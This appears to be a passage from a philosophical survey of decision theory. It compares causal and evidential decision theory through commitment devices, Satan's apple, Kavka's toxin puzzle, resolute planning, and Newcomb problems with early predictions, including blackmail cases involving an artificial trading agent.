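The Binding Principle makes both replies useless, because a device would rescue the evidential agent in each case. The principle doesn't do the same for CDT. If the predictor makes her prediction before the agent is born, an evidential agent still has a reason to bind herself to taking one box, but a causal agent doesn't, because it is too late to influence the prediction.

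| Problem | Without a device | With a device |
|---|---|---|
| Satan's apple | CDT and EDT: −9 | CDT and EDT: almost 1 |
| Ten bets | CDT: +$7; EDT: −$7 | CDT and EDT: +$7 |
| Traveller | CDT: loses four hours; EDT: loses none | CDT and EDT: lose none |
| Transparent boxes, prediction before birth | CDT and EDT: usually $1,000 | CDT: usually $1,000; EDT: usually $1,000,000 |
| Opaque box, prediction before birth | CDT: usually $1,000; EDT: usually $1,000,000 | No change |

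The principle excuses a theory's bad result only if a commitment device would remove that result. Meacham concludes that the principle would excuse EDT's loss on the series of bets but would not protect CDT from the "why ain'cha rich" argument. This is awkward for Arntzenius, who helped to write the defence behind the principle and later used the bets to defend CDT. If he accepts the principle, he can't count the $7 loss against EDT.

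A causal decision theorist might try to construct a parallel problem for EDT in which the agent knows the boxes' contents from the start, so she never has a chance to bind herself before learning them. Meacham answers that this agent never expects taking one box to make her rich, so she can't be accused of turning down riches she foresaw.

All of this matters only if riches are evidence of rationality. In *Why ain'cha rich?*, Schwarz argues that they are evidence only when everyone faces the same choice. He imagines a dinner where he lets supporters of CDT order from a five-star menu and offers supporters of EDT only rotten rat meat or stale bread. The CDT supporters eat better only because their menu is better. For Schwarz, two people face the same choice only if everything relevant outside their control is the same, including what is in the opaque box. By that standard, people who take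 both boxes always get $1,000 more than people who face the same choice and take one.

Arif Ahmed, whose book Schwarz is discussing, instead compares people who have the same information when they choose. By this standard, one-boxers do better in Newcomb's problem, and the bets don't count against EDT, because someone who knows that she will win her bet should expect more from betting on the Red Sox. In the earlier *Arntzenius on “Why ain’cha rich?”*, Ahmed and Price (2011) also object that the betting example averages returns over the wrong population of acts. They add that it is subtly incoherent, for reasons connected with Michael Dummett's work on when belief in backward causation makes sense. Schwarz thinks that neither he nor Ahmed can justify his own standard without begging the question. The one-boxer and two-boxer in Gallow's dialogue *Riches and Rationality* also disagree about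 whom to compare, and the two-boxer objects to comparing people who had different opportunities.

Others doubt that results in one problem could settle the matter. Greene (2018), in *Success-First Decision Theories*, argues that EDT's success in Newcomb problems doesn't vindicate it because the success doesn't generalise. Weatherson (2024), in *Why ain’t evidentialists rich?*, holds that for almost any two theories, each does better than the other in some case, and describes a problem with successive choices in which EDT predictably does worse than CDT.

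So a causal decision theorist who shares Schwarz's view of riches can accept the Binding Principle without much worry about Newcomb's problem. Satan's apple is harder to dismiss this way. An Eve who stops after 100 pieces and an Eve who takes them all receive the same offers from Satan, and nobody has rewarded or punished either of them in advance, so they have the same opportunities over the two minutes.

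### A different problem

Meacham rejects the Binding Principle. Gaining the power to bind herself gives Eve new options, which makes hers a different decision problem. If a theory gives Eve bad advice when she has no device, it is irrelevant that it would give her good advice if she had one.

Meacham supports this by comparing binding devices with mixed acts, which leave the choice to chance, for instance by tossing a coin. The man who has an appointment with Death has almost no hope of surviving, whichever city he picks. If he could toss a coin that Death couldn't predict, his chance would rise to 50 percent, and CDT would no longer leave him regretting every choice. Meacham finds it implausible to excuse a theory's bad results because they arise only for agents who have no such coin. Omniscience would be useful too, but we don't excuse a theory's bad advice to everybody who lacks it. Arntzenius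 himself remarks that having a chance device would "amount to a different decision situation", and the same seems true of a binding device.

The comparison isn't exact, but the difference seems to strengthen Meacham's case. An unpredictable coin gives the man a chance of survival that he couldn't get by simply choosing a city. A binding act gives Eve no new outcome, since she can accept 100 pieces and refuse the rest without any device.

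A more modest "ought implies can" principle doesn't rescue the standard theories. On this principle, it is unfair to blame a theory for a bad result that *no* theory could avoid without binding. Meacham accepts the principle but points out that some theories do avoid the result. His own cohesive decision theory allows Eve to stop, as she would have bound herself to do. The planning theories of Michael Bratman, David Gauthier and Edward McClennen go further and require her to stop if that was her plan.

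No policy is best for Eve, so the cohesive rule has to permit any that is good enough. Accepting 100 pieces is good enough, and so is accepting 101. When Satan offers piece 101, some permitted policies have her refuse it and others have her accept it, and the same is true of every later piece. If she switches policies each time, she can accept every piece without breaking the rule. To avoid this, she needs to settle on one policy and keep to it, which the rule allows but a binding device requires.

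Meacham counts these results against CDT and EDT, to be weighed with everything else, but doesn't claim that they refute either theory. He also admits that his own rule has drawbacks. Its evidential form requires an agent to leave $1,000 behind when both boxes are visibly full. It also requires a drinker to go to a bar because the best policy is to go and stay sober, even if he expects to give in once he is there.

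### What Eve could have done

The defenders' best reply is that Eve, like anyone, faces decisions one at a time, and nobody can reproach an agent who makes each of them rationally. Arntzenius and colleagues deny that rationality requires anything more of a series of decisions than it requires of each one.

They illustrate this with an infinite team of advisors devoted to Eve, each responsible for one piece. The advisors sit in separate cubicles and decide at the same time. Advisor 37 knows that he can't influence the others. If the others accept infinitely many pieces, refusing piece 37 won't keep Eve in the Garden, and if they accept finitely many, she can safely have it. So he should accept, and so should all the others, even though Eve will then have to leave. On this view, an Eve who can't bind herself is in the same position as the team. A theory that required her to refuse piece 37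 would require a choice that could only leave her worse off.

This is a good answer to the point that Eve could have stopped, because it shows that her good outcome requires her to refuse pieces that, taken one at a time, she has every reason to accept. But unlike the advisors, who can't confer, she can make a plan before the first offer and remember it at the last. This helps only if having made a good plan gives her a reason to follow it when she would gain by abandoning it, and the two sides disagree about whether it does.

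The reply is also less relevant to the bets. A single game already has an expected loss of 70 cents for the evidential agent, so her losses don't come from any interaction between her choices. Her defenders have to say that once she has heard the announcement, the value a policy had beforehand no longer matters. Causal decision theorists make the same claim about the hitchhiker at the cash machine.

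Bales, in *Bad Apples and Broken Ladders*, defends CDT without relying on the Binding Principle. Eve's losses would show that CDT was at fault only if failing to get the best available result were a sign of irrationality. But in her problem, every series of choices is worse than some other. If she stops after 100 pieces, she could have had 101. No theory can lead her to a series she couldn't have improved on, so Bales concludes that CDT's failure to do so is no objection. Bales is also willing to say that CDT doesn't apply to every infinite problem. Arntzenius and colleagues call this restriction "craven" and would accept it only as a last resort.

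But the argument treats all shortfalls alike. If Eve stops after 100 pieces, she misses the upper limit by less than 10⁻³⁰, and if she takes every piece, she misses it by 10. It seems reasonable to forgive a theory for the first shortfall but not the second. Bales warns against giving special weight to whether an agent ends up below her starting point, but this objection doesn't depend on where Eve started.

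Excusing Eve also has a drawback, as *Satan, Saint Peter and Saint Petersburg* (Bartha, Barker and Hájek 2014) shows. A well-known argument against circular preferences is that they turn an agent into a "money pump". Someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A will pay for each exchange and end up where she began, but poorer. Eve can be exploited in the same way, even though her preferences aren't circular. Starting with nothing, she would pay a little for the first piece, less for the second, and so on through the whole apple. She would then pay again to give it all back and return to the Garden. The value of what she has approaches 1 as she adds pieces, but drops to −9 when she has infinitely many. Bartha, Barker and Hájek call this a "discontinuity at infinity".

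They consider whether binding, or a more careful account of Eve's deliberation, could solve the problem. They conclude that if neither can, money-pump arguments are invalid, because Eve can be exploited even though her preferences have no obvious fault. A defender who calls her rational but unlucky therefore loses one of the usual arguments against circular preferences. Arntzenius and colleagues similarly hold that Dutch book arguments have no force in infinite cases. These arguments try to show that someone is irrational by finding bets that she would accept and that together guarantee a loss. Dutch book arguments would still apply to ordinary decisions, but the exception for infinite cases doesn't help the bettor or the traveller, because ten games and five hours in the desert are finite.

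## Kavka's toxin puzzle: binding oneself by decision alone

The dispute over Eve was ultimately about whether making a good plan gives an agent a reason to carry it out. The toxin puzzle isolates this question because its rules forbid all external commitment devices.

In *The Toxin Puzzle*, Kavka (1983) imagines an eccentric billionaire who shows someone a vial of toxin. Drinking it would make her painfully ill for a day but have no lasting effects. He will pay her $1,000,000 tomorrow morning if, at midnight tonight, she intends to drink the toxin tomorrow afternoon. A brain scanner that she trusts will check for the intention. She is free to change her mind once she has the money.

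She can't win the million by intending to drink while planning to leave the vial alone, because someone who plans to change her mind tomorrow doesn't intend to drink. At most, Kavka remarks, she intends to intend to. Her son, a strategist at the Pentagon, suggests a commitment device. She could sign a contract that gives everything she owns to her least favourite political party if she doesn't drink, or arrange for a hitman to kill her if she doesn't. Either would get her the million, though she would be ill for a day. Her daughter, a lawyer, then finds that the billionaire's terms forbid such incentives, along with hypnosis and deliberate forgetting. A promise to herself would help only if she were the sort of person who never releases herself from one, and Kavka stipulates that she isn't.

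Suppose she would pay $1,000 to avoid the illness. Her possible results are these:

| At midnight | Drinks | Doesn't drink |
|---|---|---|
| Intends to drink | $999,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Doesn't intend to drink | −$1,000 | $0 |

Subtracting $1,000,000 from three of these figures gives the hitchhiker's payoffs for rescue with payment, rescue without payment, and death. The fourth figure is for drinking without having intended to, which is like paying a driver who never stopped.

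In the afternoon, she does $1,000 better by not drinking, whichever row she is in, so CDT recommends not drinking. EDT does too, because she has already seen her bank balance and drinking would give her no further evidence about it. If she couldn't see the balance, EDT might give her a reason to drink, provided that drinkers had usually won. Kavka rules this out by having her nephew, a private investigator, find either that nobody has had the offer before or that past winners drank less often than past losers.

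### Why she can't simply intend

Kavka thinks that intentions are dispositions to act, based on reasons for acting. If they were commands to oneself, the agent could win the million dollars by giving the command at midnight. But the money gives her a reason to intend to drink the toxin and no reason to drink it, and she can no more intend something because intending it would pay than believe something because believing it would pay.

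Levy (2009), in *On the Rationalist Solution to Gregory Kavka's Toxin Puzzle*, sets out the argument in steps. Nothing the agent does in the afternoon can affect whether she has won, so she will have no good reason to drink and a substantial reason not to. She knows this tonight. Nobody can intend to do something they believe they will have no good reason to do and a substantial reason not to do. So she can't form the intention, and she can't win the money.

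The claim that nobody can intend to drink the toxin without a reason to drink it is too strong. Rudy-Hiller (2019), in *So why can't you intend to drink the toxin?*, discusses a counterexample by the philosopher Alfred Mele. Ted suffers from a curse that makes him drink any toxin he comes across, and he controls only whether he does so intentionally. His intentions also last until he finds a good reason to drop them. Ted can accept the billionaire's offer and form the intention because he is going to drink anyway, even though he has nothing to gain from drinking. Mele concludes that the rest of us can't form the intention because we are convinced that we won't even try to drink. Rudy-Hiller traces that conviction to our expectation that we will have no motive that could explain our drinking.

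If Mele is right, someone who trusted her own resolutions could win. The puzzle is therefore a good test of Meacham's second sense of binding, in which an agent has no extra options but always carries out her plans. Such an agent would form the intention, collect the million, drink the toxin and finish $999,000 ahead. She might not even need to carry out her plans every time. Mele's condition requires only that she isn't convinced she won't try, so a person who keeps three in five of her resolutions could perhaps intend to drink in good faith. Eve, by contrast, gained nothing from a resolution that had even a tiny independent chance of lapsing at each piece.

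### Sophisticated and resolute agents

A sophisticated agent predicts what she will want later and plans only what she will be willing to do when the time comes. Strotz's consumer did this when she settled for the best plan her later self would follow. In the toxin puzzle, a sophisticated agent foresees that she won't drink, so she forms no intention to drink and gets nothing. In the desert, she can't honestly promise to pay, and the driver very probably leaves her there. She would gladly use a deposit or a hitman if she could, and much of the case for commitment devices assumes agents like her.

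Edward McClennen's resolute agent adopts the plan that will serve her best and carries it out even if she would prefer to abandon it when the time comes, so she drinks the toxin and pays the driver. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, McClennen and David Gauthier hold that being rational means deliberating in the way that best serves one's concerns. By this standard, an agent who always picks the best act available at the moment deliberates badly, because she misses the million.

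Gauthier's defence, in *Assure and Threaten* (1994), begins with two neighbouring farmers whose crops will ripen a week apart. Both would do better by harvesting together. The farmer whose crops ripen first will retire to Florida after the harvest, cares nothing for his neighbour and is a poor liar. The neighbour will help him only if he can sincerely say that he will help in return. If the first farmer judges each act only by its consequences, he knows that he won't help, so he harvests alone.

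Gauthier proposes that the farmer compare whole courses of action instead. Giving a sincere assurance and honouring it is better for him than harvesting alone. Breaking a sincere assurance would be better still, but he can't choose that course, because his assurance isn't sincere if he already plans to break it. So he should give his word and keep it. The hitchhiker's problem has the same structure, and an agent who follows Gauthier's reasoning pays the driver.

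Gauthier also considers changing the situation so that helping the neighbour would be in the farmer's interest. He dismisses this as "a dodge", since it would almost certainly be more burdensome than a simple assurance and wouldn't address the fault in the farmer's reasoning. Yudkowsky and Soares later made much the same two complaints about precommitment.

Gauthier's reasoning implies that the woman with the vial should compare $999,000 with nothing, and drink. Levy accepts that intending and drinking is the better course but denies that this makes drinking rational. If a course of action is rational because it has better results than the alternative, then drinking should be judged by its results too, and not drinking has better results. Levy concludes that a rational course of action can include an irrational act. Gauthier therefore needs a further argument that drinking is rational if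 the course is, though Levy's argument doesn't rule one out. Causal decision theorists find the same gap in the argument from precommitment.

### Plans that have already paid

Gauthier's agent resembles an updateless one in the toxin and desert cases, but not in cases involving threats. MacIntosh (2013) lists as one of Gauthier's conditions that it is never rational to act on an intention if one expects to end up worse off than if one had never formed it. It is also irrational to form an intention to do such an act.

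In an invented example, an agent can make a threat that only works if it is sincere. It has a 99% chance of succeeding, which would gain him $1,000. If it fails, carrying it out costs him $5,000. The policy of making the threat and carrying it out if it fails has an expected value of 0.99 × $1,000 − 0.01 × $5,000 = $940. If the only alternative is to make no effective threat, an updateless agent adopts this policy and pays the $5,000 if the threat fails. Gauthier's agent wouldn't carry out the failed threat, because he would end up $5,000 worse off than if he had never made it, so he can't make it sincerely.

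Gauthier's earlier view was closer to the updateless one. Parfit (2001) tests it on a woman who has good reason to become someone who ignores threats. By bad luck, a man then threatens to blow them both up unless she gives him a coconut. Gauthier's earlier view implies that she is rational to ignore him, even though she knows that doing so will kill her. On his revised view, it is rational to act on a disposition if one has reason to believe that acquiring it *made* one's life go better. So Gauthier's drinker and hitchhiker keep to plans that have already benefited them, and he no longer asks anyone to keep to a plan just because it was a good gamble.

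### Regret at the end of a plan

Michael Bratman also thinks that rational agents should usually stick to their plans, but he gives a different answer about the toxin. *Toxin, Temptation, and the Stability of Intention* (Bratman 1998) starts from the way people settle on partial plans, fill them in as they go and use them to coordinate with others. Bratman places two conditions on plans. An agent shouldn't form an intention that she believes she should rationally abandon when the time comes (quoted in a lecture handout from MIT OpenCourseWare), and she shouldn't expect to regret having stuck to the plan once it is over.

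The retirement saver passes this test, because at the end she will be glad if she has saved her money and will regret it if she has repeatedly given in and spent it. The drinker fails, because at the end of her plan she will be ill and no richer than if she had left the vial alone. So Bratman's agent doesn't drink, and since she foresees this, she can't rationally intend to. By the same reasoning, a purely selfish hitchhiker will wish afterwards that he had kept the $1,000, so he won't pay, and he needs a deposit. Planning in Bratman's sense therefore protects people from temporary changes of preference, but it doesn't get them the rewards of having a plan that somebody else can detect.

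Hinchman (2017), in *What on Earth Was I Thinking?*, asks instead whether the agent will regret having *trusted* her earlier intention. This may not help the drinker either. Levy quotes an earlier paper in which Hinchman holds that the drinker can't form the intention to drink without "ignorance, manifest irrationality or external measures".

The Encyclopedia entry reports that philosophers agree much more about temptation than about the toxin. Warren Quinn's self-torturer receives $10,000 each time he turns up an electric current by an amount too small to feel, and he will end in agony if he never stops. Most philosophers think a good theory of rationality should require him to stop, but they don't agree that it should require anyone to drink the toxin. Examples of temptation, such as saving and dieting, therefore give little support to paying the driver, because the person in them will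 be glad to have kept to her plan.

Chrisoula Andreou, who wrote that entry, gives a more recent defence of resoluteness in *Commitment and Resoluteness in Rational Choice*. She suggests that if rational agents can be resolute, they may need precommitment devices only to make up for "irrational irresoluteness". She points out that a habitual procrastinator may also put off arranging a device. She also questions the contrast between the best way of deliberating and the best act, arguing that the verdicts on them conflict only if we judge one as a whole and the other moment by moment.

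Judging courses of action as wholes favours the woman who intends to drink the toxin and then drinks it, and the hitchhiker who pays, whereas judging moment by moment favours neither. Andreou's point therefore meets Levy's demand that we judge courses and acts in the same way, but we could meet that demand with either method, and the point doesn't by itself settle which to use.

### Causes and reasons

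On Jon Elster's account, committing oneself means acting now so that fewer options remain later. Verbeek (2007), in *Rational Self-Commitment*, illustrates this with a modern Ulysses, who is walking home to dinner with Penelope. His route passes a bar called the Sirens, and he expects that when his friends call out to him, he will prefer to join them. Elster would have him take another street. Deciding to walk past the bar isn't enough, because Elster defines preferring one thing to another as choosing it when offered both. By that definition, nobody who prefers to stay well can choose to drink the toxin, and only a device could make her do it.

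Verbeek objects that this gives Ulysses' decision no role in justifying what he does. He also rejects Scott Shapiro's suggestion that a genuine decision itself removes the other option, because deciding would then always prevent weakness of will, and we could never criticise anyone for failing to act on a genuine decision. In Verbeek's view, Ulysses can still enter the bar, but his decision makes it irrational to do so. Ulysses has reason to decide early because he may judge badly under pressure at the door, and the decision can protect him from a last-minute mistake only if he doesn't reconsider it unless he learns something new.

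*Decisions, Diachronic Autonomy & the Division of Deliberative Labor* (Ferrero, 2010) likewise distinguishes decisions from precommitments, which manipulate a later choice by adding considerations that have nothing to do with its merits. A decision gives the agent a reason to act as she decided without weighing everything again, which saves effort. But she may rely on the decision only if she is justified in believing she would reach the same conclusion by thinking it through again.

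Both accounts make good sense of ordinary decisions, but they don't help the drinker. If she reconsidered in the afternoon, she would decide not to drink the toxin, so Ferrero's condition fails. Verbeek's rule seems to fit her case better, because she has learned nothing unexpected, but it exists to guard against poor judgement later. She has a clear head, plenty of time and no reason to think she understood the matter better at midnight. A selfish hitchhiker at the cash machine is in the same position.

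Verbeek does think decisions can sometimes create reasons of other kinds. A mother with one treat and two equally deserving children decides to give it to Peter if a coin lands heads and to Jane if it lands tails. Once it lands tails, fairness requires her to give it to Jane because of that decision. Broome (2001), in *Are Intentions Reasons?*, denies that intentions create reasons, since people could then justify an unjustified act just by deciding to do it. He thinks intentions only impose requirements of consistency. According to Verbeek, Broome allows an agent to meet such a requirement either by acting or by giving up the intention, and the drinker can give hers up after breakfast. Even if Verbeek is right about the mother, his example depends on what is fair to the children, and not drinking the toxin is unfair to nobody.

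### Whether human resolutions bind

A sceptic can say that a remembered resolution is only advice from an earlier self. Govert den Hartogh, whose view Verbeek discusses, compares an earlier decision to a doctor's orders, which a patient should follow while she has reason to think the doctor knows better. The drinker's earlier self didn't know better, and stood to gain a million dollars by being convinced that she should drink. So in the afternoon the drinker can ignore the advice, even if she is grateful for the money.

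However, people often do carry out their plans without reconsidering them. Verbeek, following Bratman, observes that we usually stop thinking about a question once we have settled it. This is a fair description of ordinary life, and it means that resolutions have more influence than advice. But most plans are easy not to reconsider because doing so would be tedious and would probably change nothing. At midnight, the drinker knows she has an excellent reason to reconsider hers. *Guard against temptation* raises the same two problems for theories on which it is rational not to reconsider: how someone can be motivated to follow a plan that she now judges to be wrong, and how she can rationally form it if she predicts that her judgement will shift.

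Some people may nevertheless be stubborn enough to drink. Their stubbornness counts as a commitment device when, having resolved to drink, they do so without making any further choice. CDT and EDT can both recommend forming such a resolution at midnight, and the woman doesn't violate either theory by drinking in the afternoon, because she has nothing left to decide. Deliberately giving herself the habit of carrying out resolutions automatically would probably break the billionaire's rules, but a person who already had it could collect the money.

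Suppose instead that she sees that drinking will make her ill for a day and gain her nothing, and still drinks because that was her plan. Her willpower is then worth $999,000 to her, but only because she has stopped following CDT or EDT, as Meacham argued of willpower in general. A defender of CDT who tells the hitchhiker to "just precommit", meaning that he should resolve to pay and then choose to do it, is recommending McClennen's theory.

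A resolute agent keeps to a plan she has actually made, whereas an updateless agent acts on the plan she *would* have made, even if she never made it. This difference doesn't matter in the toxin and desert cases, where the agent knows the problem before the scanner or the driver examines her. It matters if somebody predicts her choice before she has had any occasion to plan.

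## Newcomb's problem with an early prediction: commitments that come too late

In the standard Newcomb problem, the agent usually hears about the game only after the predictor has filled the opaque box B or left it empty. A causal agent then takes both boxes. But if it hears about the game before the predictor has studied the agent, it will want to bind itself to taking only B. If the predictor is right 99 percent of the time, this raises the chance that B is full from 1 percent to 99 percent. That increase is worth $980,000 on average, and the commitment costs the agent the $1,000 in box A. Schwarz calls it uncontroversial that such an agent should commit itself if it can.

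The agent doesn't have to be confident that it is in time. Suppose it receives an invitation to play and can't tell whether the predictor has already studied it. Write *q* for the probability that she hasn't. On average, binding itself then gains the agent

*q* × $980,000 − $1,000

because it gives up the $1,000 in any case and improves its chance of a full box only if the prediction is still to come. It breaks even when *q* is 1 in 980, or just over 0.1 percent. If *q* is 1 percent, a free device is worth $8,800.

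Weber (2016) finds a similar threshold by making the agent uncertain about who moves first. A risk-neutral agent takes one box if it assigns a high enough probability to the predictor moving after the choice. A probability of 0.1 percent is enough, according to EPFL's notice about this work, *Newcomb's Paradox Resolved! Paper to appear in Theory and Decision*. That is $1,000 divided by $1,000,000, the break-even point for a predictor who never errs.

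Committing early achieves nothing if the predictor doesn't pick up on it. *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* (Neal, 2026) describes Newcomb problems that somebody could stage today, with a predictor who relies on statistical patterns in facts like a participant's age and grades. She needn't be very accurate, because with these sums EDT favours taking only B whenever she is right more than 50.05 percent of the time. But a private commitment doesn't change the participant's age or grades. If the predictor measures nothing that the commitment affects, the participant loses $1,000 by committing and gains nothing, however early the commitment is made.

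Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, states the general condition. He imagines a policy-maker who can get a whole population to follow one decision theory. Let Δ be the increase in the chance that the predictor expects people to take both boxes if they all follow CDT instead of EDT. If their beliefs about the game are correct and the predictor is accurate enough for EDT to favour one box, CDT earns them more only when

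Δ < small sum ÷ large sum

With the usual prizes, the right-hand side is 0.001. Δ is zero if the predictor uses only age, sex and education, but it may be large if she can read eye movements or neural activity. The calculation about the invitation has the same form. Binding raises the chance of a full box by 0.98 × *q*, so it is worth doing if 0.98 × *q* is more than 0.001.

### A prediction from before the agent could act

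Now suppose the predictor bases her prediction on the agent's DNA at birth. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) point out in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* that CDT then recommends taking both boxes from any standpoint after the birth. If the predictor made her prediction before the agent existed, the agent had no chance to commit beforehand.

No later commitment changes this. With *q* at zero, the formula gives a loss of $1,000, so the agent would turn down a free device and pay up to $1,000 to avoid having one imposed on it. Making the commitment more public or harder to break doesn't help, because the boxes' contents don't depend on anything the agent does now.

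A causal agent that can bind itself therefore treats similar problems differently depending on when the prediction was made. Soares and Fallenstein work out that if such an agent could rewrite its own way of deciding at a time *t*, it would from then on do whatever causal reasoning at *t* would have judged best. Suppose it does this on a Monday, and two predictors later offer it identical pairs of boxes, one having scanned it on Sunday and the other on Tuesday. It takes both boxes from the predictor that scanned it on Sunday and only box B from the other. If it can't tell the predictors apart, it takes only box B whenever it thinks the chance of a Tuesday scan is better than 1 in 980.

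A commitment can influence the prediction only if it is made before the predictor gathers her information. If she predicts on Wednesday using Sunday's scan, a commitment made on Monday is too late.

An evidential agent has no such cut-off, because deciding today to take only box B is evidence even about what the predictor found in its DNA. It doesn't need a commitment device as long as the box stays shut. Its commitments can still come too late, but the deadline depends on what it has learned.

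A problem from Soares and Fallenstein shows this. An artificial agent that trades shares thinks there is a 0.4 percent chance of a scandal that would cost it $150 million. An honest researcher, who predicts the agent perfectly, finds out whether the scandal will happen. He sends the agent a message asking for $100 million only if either there is no scandal and the agent will pay, or there is a scandal and the agent won't pay. He explains this rule in the message. Once the message arrives, an evidential agent pays, because paying would mean that there is no scandal and refusing would mean that there is one. A causal agent refuses, because paying can't prevent a scandal.

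Before any message arrives, the two policies have these expected losses:

Pay if asked: 0.996 × $100 million + 0.004 × $150 million = $100.2 million

Refuse if asked: 0.004 × $150 million = $0.6 million

So an evidential agent would pay up to $99.6 million to bind itself to refusing, even after the researcher has made his prediction, provided the message hasn't arrived. Once it has read the message, it no longer wants the commitment device. The causal agent never needs one here, because it refuses anyway.

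### Blackmail and stolen code

A causal agent is vulnerable to ordinary blackmail. In Soares and Fallenstein's example, a researcher has written a virus that will crash the market and cost him and a trading agent at least $150 million each. Once he releases it, it will stop only if the agent pays $100 million within a day. He is cautious and has the agent's source code, so he releases the virus only if he is quite sure that the agent will pay. After the release, a causal agent pays because losing $100 million is better than losing at least $150 million. The researcher foresees this and releases the virus.

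If the agent can bind itself to refusing before he reads its code, he leaves it alone. Binding can be worthwhile even if he sometimes predicts wrongly. Suppose he is right with probability *p* about payers and refusers alike. Payers lose $100 million × *p* on average and refusers lose $150 million × (1 − *p*), so binding is worthwhile if he is right more than 60 percent of the time. Yudkowsky and Soares note that EDT has the same weakness in a similar case, and that both kinds of agent would pay for a chance to bind themselves.

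The "retro" version changes only the timing. The researcher has obtained a copy of the agent's original code. The agent knows this and can still modify itself before he decides whether to release the virus. He takes that into account, and tries to work out from the old code whether the agent will install a patch that makes it refuse. Under CDT, the agent treats his conclusion as already settled by the code:

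| | The old code implies that the agent will patch itself | The old code implies that it won't |
|---|---|---|
| Install the patch | $0 | −$150 million |
| Don't install it | $0 | −$100 million |

Leaving the patch out is never worse and may be $50 million better, so the causal agent leaves it out. Soares and Fallenstein calculate that if the agent is sure the researcher expects this, it would even pay $49 million to avoid having the patch. The researcher can follow this reasoning, so he releases the virus and collects his money. An evidential agent would install the patch, because installing it is evidence that the old code implied it would.

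Soares and Fallenstein add that a causal agent would refuse the patch even if it got the chance before the theft, because a patch only changes the agent from then on and the researcher will be reading its original code. The updateless version of CDT, which resists ordinary blackmail without a device, also pays in the retro version. Before the theft, a causal agent could usefully destroy every copy of its original code, since that would affect what the researcher could read, but nobody can do the equivalent with a prediction that already exists.

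### Whether the split is a defect

Yudkowsky and Soares think CDT is flawed because it advises an agent to stop using CDT for future problems but keep using it for those already under way. Burgess and Joyce, whom they name as disagreeing, consider this inconsistency over time rational. Burgess argues that until the predictor in Newcomb's problem has gathered her information, the agent can influence what goes into the opaque box and should commit to taking only that box. Afterwards, it should take both boxes.

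This position is coherent, because the only thing that has changed is what the agent can affect. A gambler who would buy a ticket before a race but not after it isn't being inconsistent, and on Burgess's view neither is the agent in Newcomb's problem.

Retro blackmail makes the position seem to lead to greater losses, but doesn't refute it. Agents that install the patch escape, but a causal decision theorist will say that they escape because of how their makers wrote them, and that installing it brings them no further benefit. The same dispute arises over the people who leave Newcomb's problem rich. But the losses from retro blackmail can recur. In the original problem, the agent misses a prize because of one old prediction, whereas here anyone who gets hold of the old code can create a new problem whenever they like, and the agent will always think it began too early for a commitment to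 help.

The disagreement matters less for an agent's designer. Soares and Fallenstein observe that CDT favours building agents that refuse blackmail, since the designer acts before anyone can read the code. A causal decision theorist writing a trading program would therefore have a causal reason not to make it follow CDT, but that reason doesn't help a program that is already running.

### Deciding before the prediction

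Spohn (2012), in *Reversing 30 years of discussion*, argues that a follower of CDT should take one box without any external device. He had defended taking both boxes since 1976. The usual causal graph of the problem has an act, a prediction and a payoff, with no arrow from the act to the prediction. Spohn adds a node for the decision, by which he means the whole state of belief, desire and intention that produces the act, and draws arrows from it to both the act and the prediction. If this graph is correct, deciding to take one box causes the predictor to fill that box, and CDT recommends deciding that way.

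Removing the decision from the graph leaves an arrow from the act back to the earlier prediction. Spohn calls it a "shadow arrow" because it reflects a common cause of the act and the prediction, not any influence on the past.

Ellery Eells had used a different graph, in which some unknown earlier factor causes both the prediction and the decision. An agent that knows its own state of mind then learns nothing more about that factor from its act, so it takes both boxes. Spohn explains the contrast with two examples about smoking. If a gene causes both cancer and the desire to smoke, abstaining doesn't lower the risk of cancer. But if the desire itself caused cancer, by some route other than smoking, a rational person would avoid the desire and therefore wouldn't smoke.

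Spohn's graph suits the toxin puzzle, where the billionaire asks for a decision before midnight. Spohn counts someone as having decided only if she has also ruled out reconsidering, and he concludes that she should decide to drink and then do it. In Newcomb's problem, however, the agent may first think about boxes and predictors after the prediction. Spohn replies that the agent may have been "committed to one-box all along" and merely discovers this by deliberating. He compares this to people believing that there are no polar bears in Africa before anyone asks them. He admits that this may be the weak part of his account.

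Neal objects that people can reconsider an earlier view and reach a different conclusion. In his version of the problem, participants have ample time to think after the predictor has filled the boxes, because earlier thinking might influence her. His objection seems right about many people, especially those who find the problem hard. People can believe that Africa has no polar bears without deliberating, but philosophers, including Spohn, have changed their minds about Newcomb's problem after years of work.

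Some agents may nevertheless have a settled disposition to take one box, and a predictor could detect it. Schwarz reads Spohn as recommending that we all bind ourselves in advance to take one box in any Newcomb problem we might meet. On that reading, the disposition is a commitment device and, like other commitment devices, works only if it was in place before the predictor collected her information. It doesn't help with the predictor who reads DNA at birth, because the genes come first and influence both the disposition and the prediction, as in Eells's graph. Spohn therefore keeps a deadline but moves it back from when the agent hears about the problem to when its outlook took shape.

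*Unboxing the Concepts in Newcomb's Paradox*, a reply to Spohn, also concludes that the agent should take one box. It adds the agent's non-causal knowledge to the causal model. Many causal decision theorists would object that an agent guided by such knowledge no longer follows CDT.

### An agent that might be the prediction

Cooper and colleagues leave CDT unchanged and ask what the agent should believe about its own location. A predictor could forecast a choice by simulating the person who will make it. If the simulation is good enough, an agent in front of the boxes can't tell whether it is the real one or the simulated one. If it is the simulated one, its choice will cause the predictor to fill box B or leave it empty. With even odds and a perfect predictor, a causal agent calculates the advantage of taking only B as

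0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000 = $499,500

Any chance above 1 in 1,001 of being the simulation would be enough to make the agent take one box. It does so without having bound itself to anything, because for all it knows, the prediction is still under way. But it has to want money for the real agent even if it is a simulation, and a completely selfish agent might not.

The same belief would protect a causal agent from retro blackmail. Suppose the agent is deciding whether to install the patch and thinks it is equally likely to be the real agent or a copy run by the researcher. If it is the copy, installing the patch prevents the blackmail and saves the real agent $100 million. If it is the real agent and the copy didn't install the patch, installing it costs $50 million. The possible saving is larger than the possible loss, so the agent installs the patch.

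When the predictor is less reliable, it matters how the agent divides its belief among the positions it might be in. Cooper and colleagues consider a predictor who is right 75 percent of the time. She tosses a coin. On tails, she simulates the agent and fills box B if the simulation takes only that box. On heads, she decides at random whether to fill it. The three possible positions are the real agent after heads, the real agent after tails, and the simulation after tails. A rule called thirding gives each position a probability of 1/3, because the agent can expect to occupy them equally often. Another rule, halfing, gives heads a probability of 1/2 and splits the other half equally between the two positions after tails, so the simulation gets 1/4.

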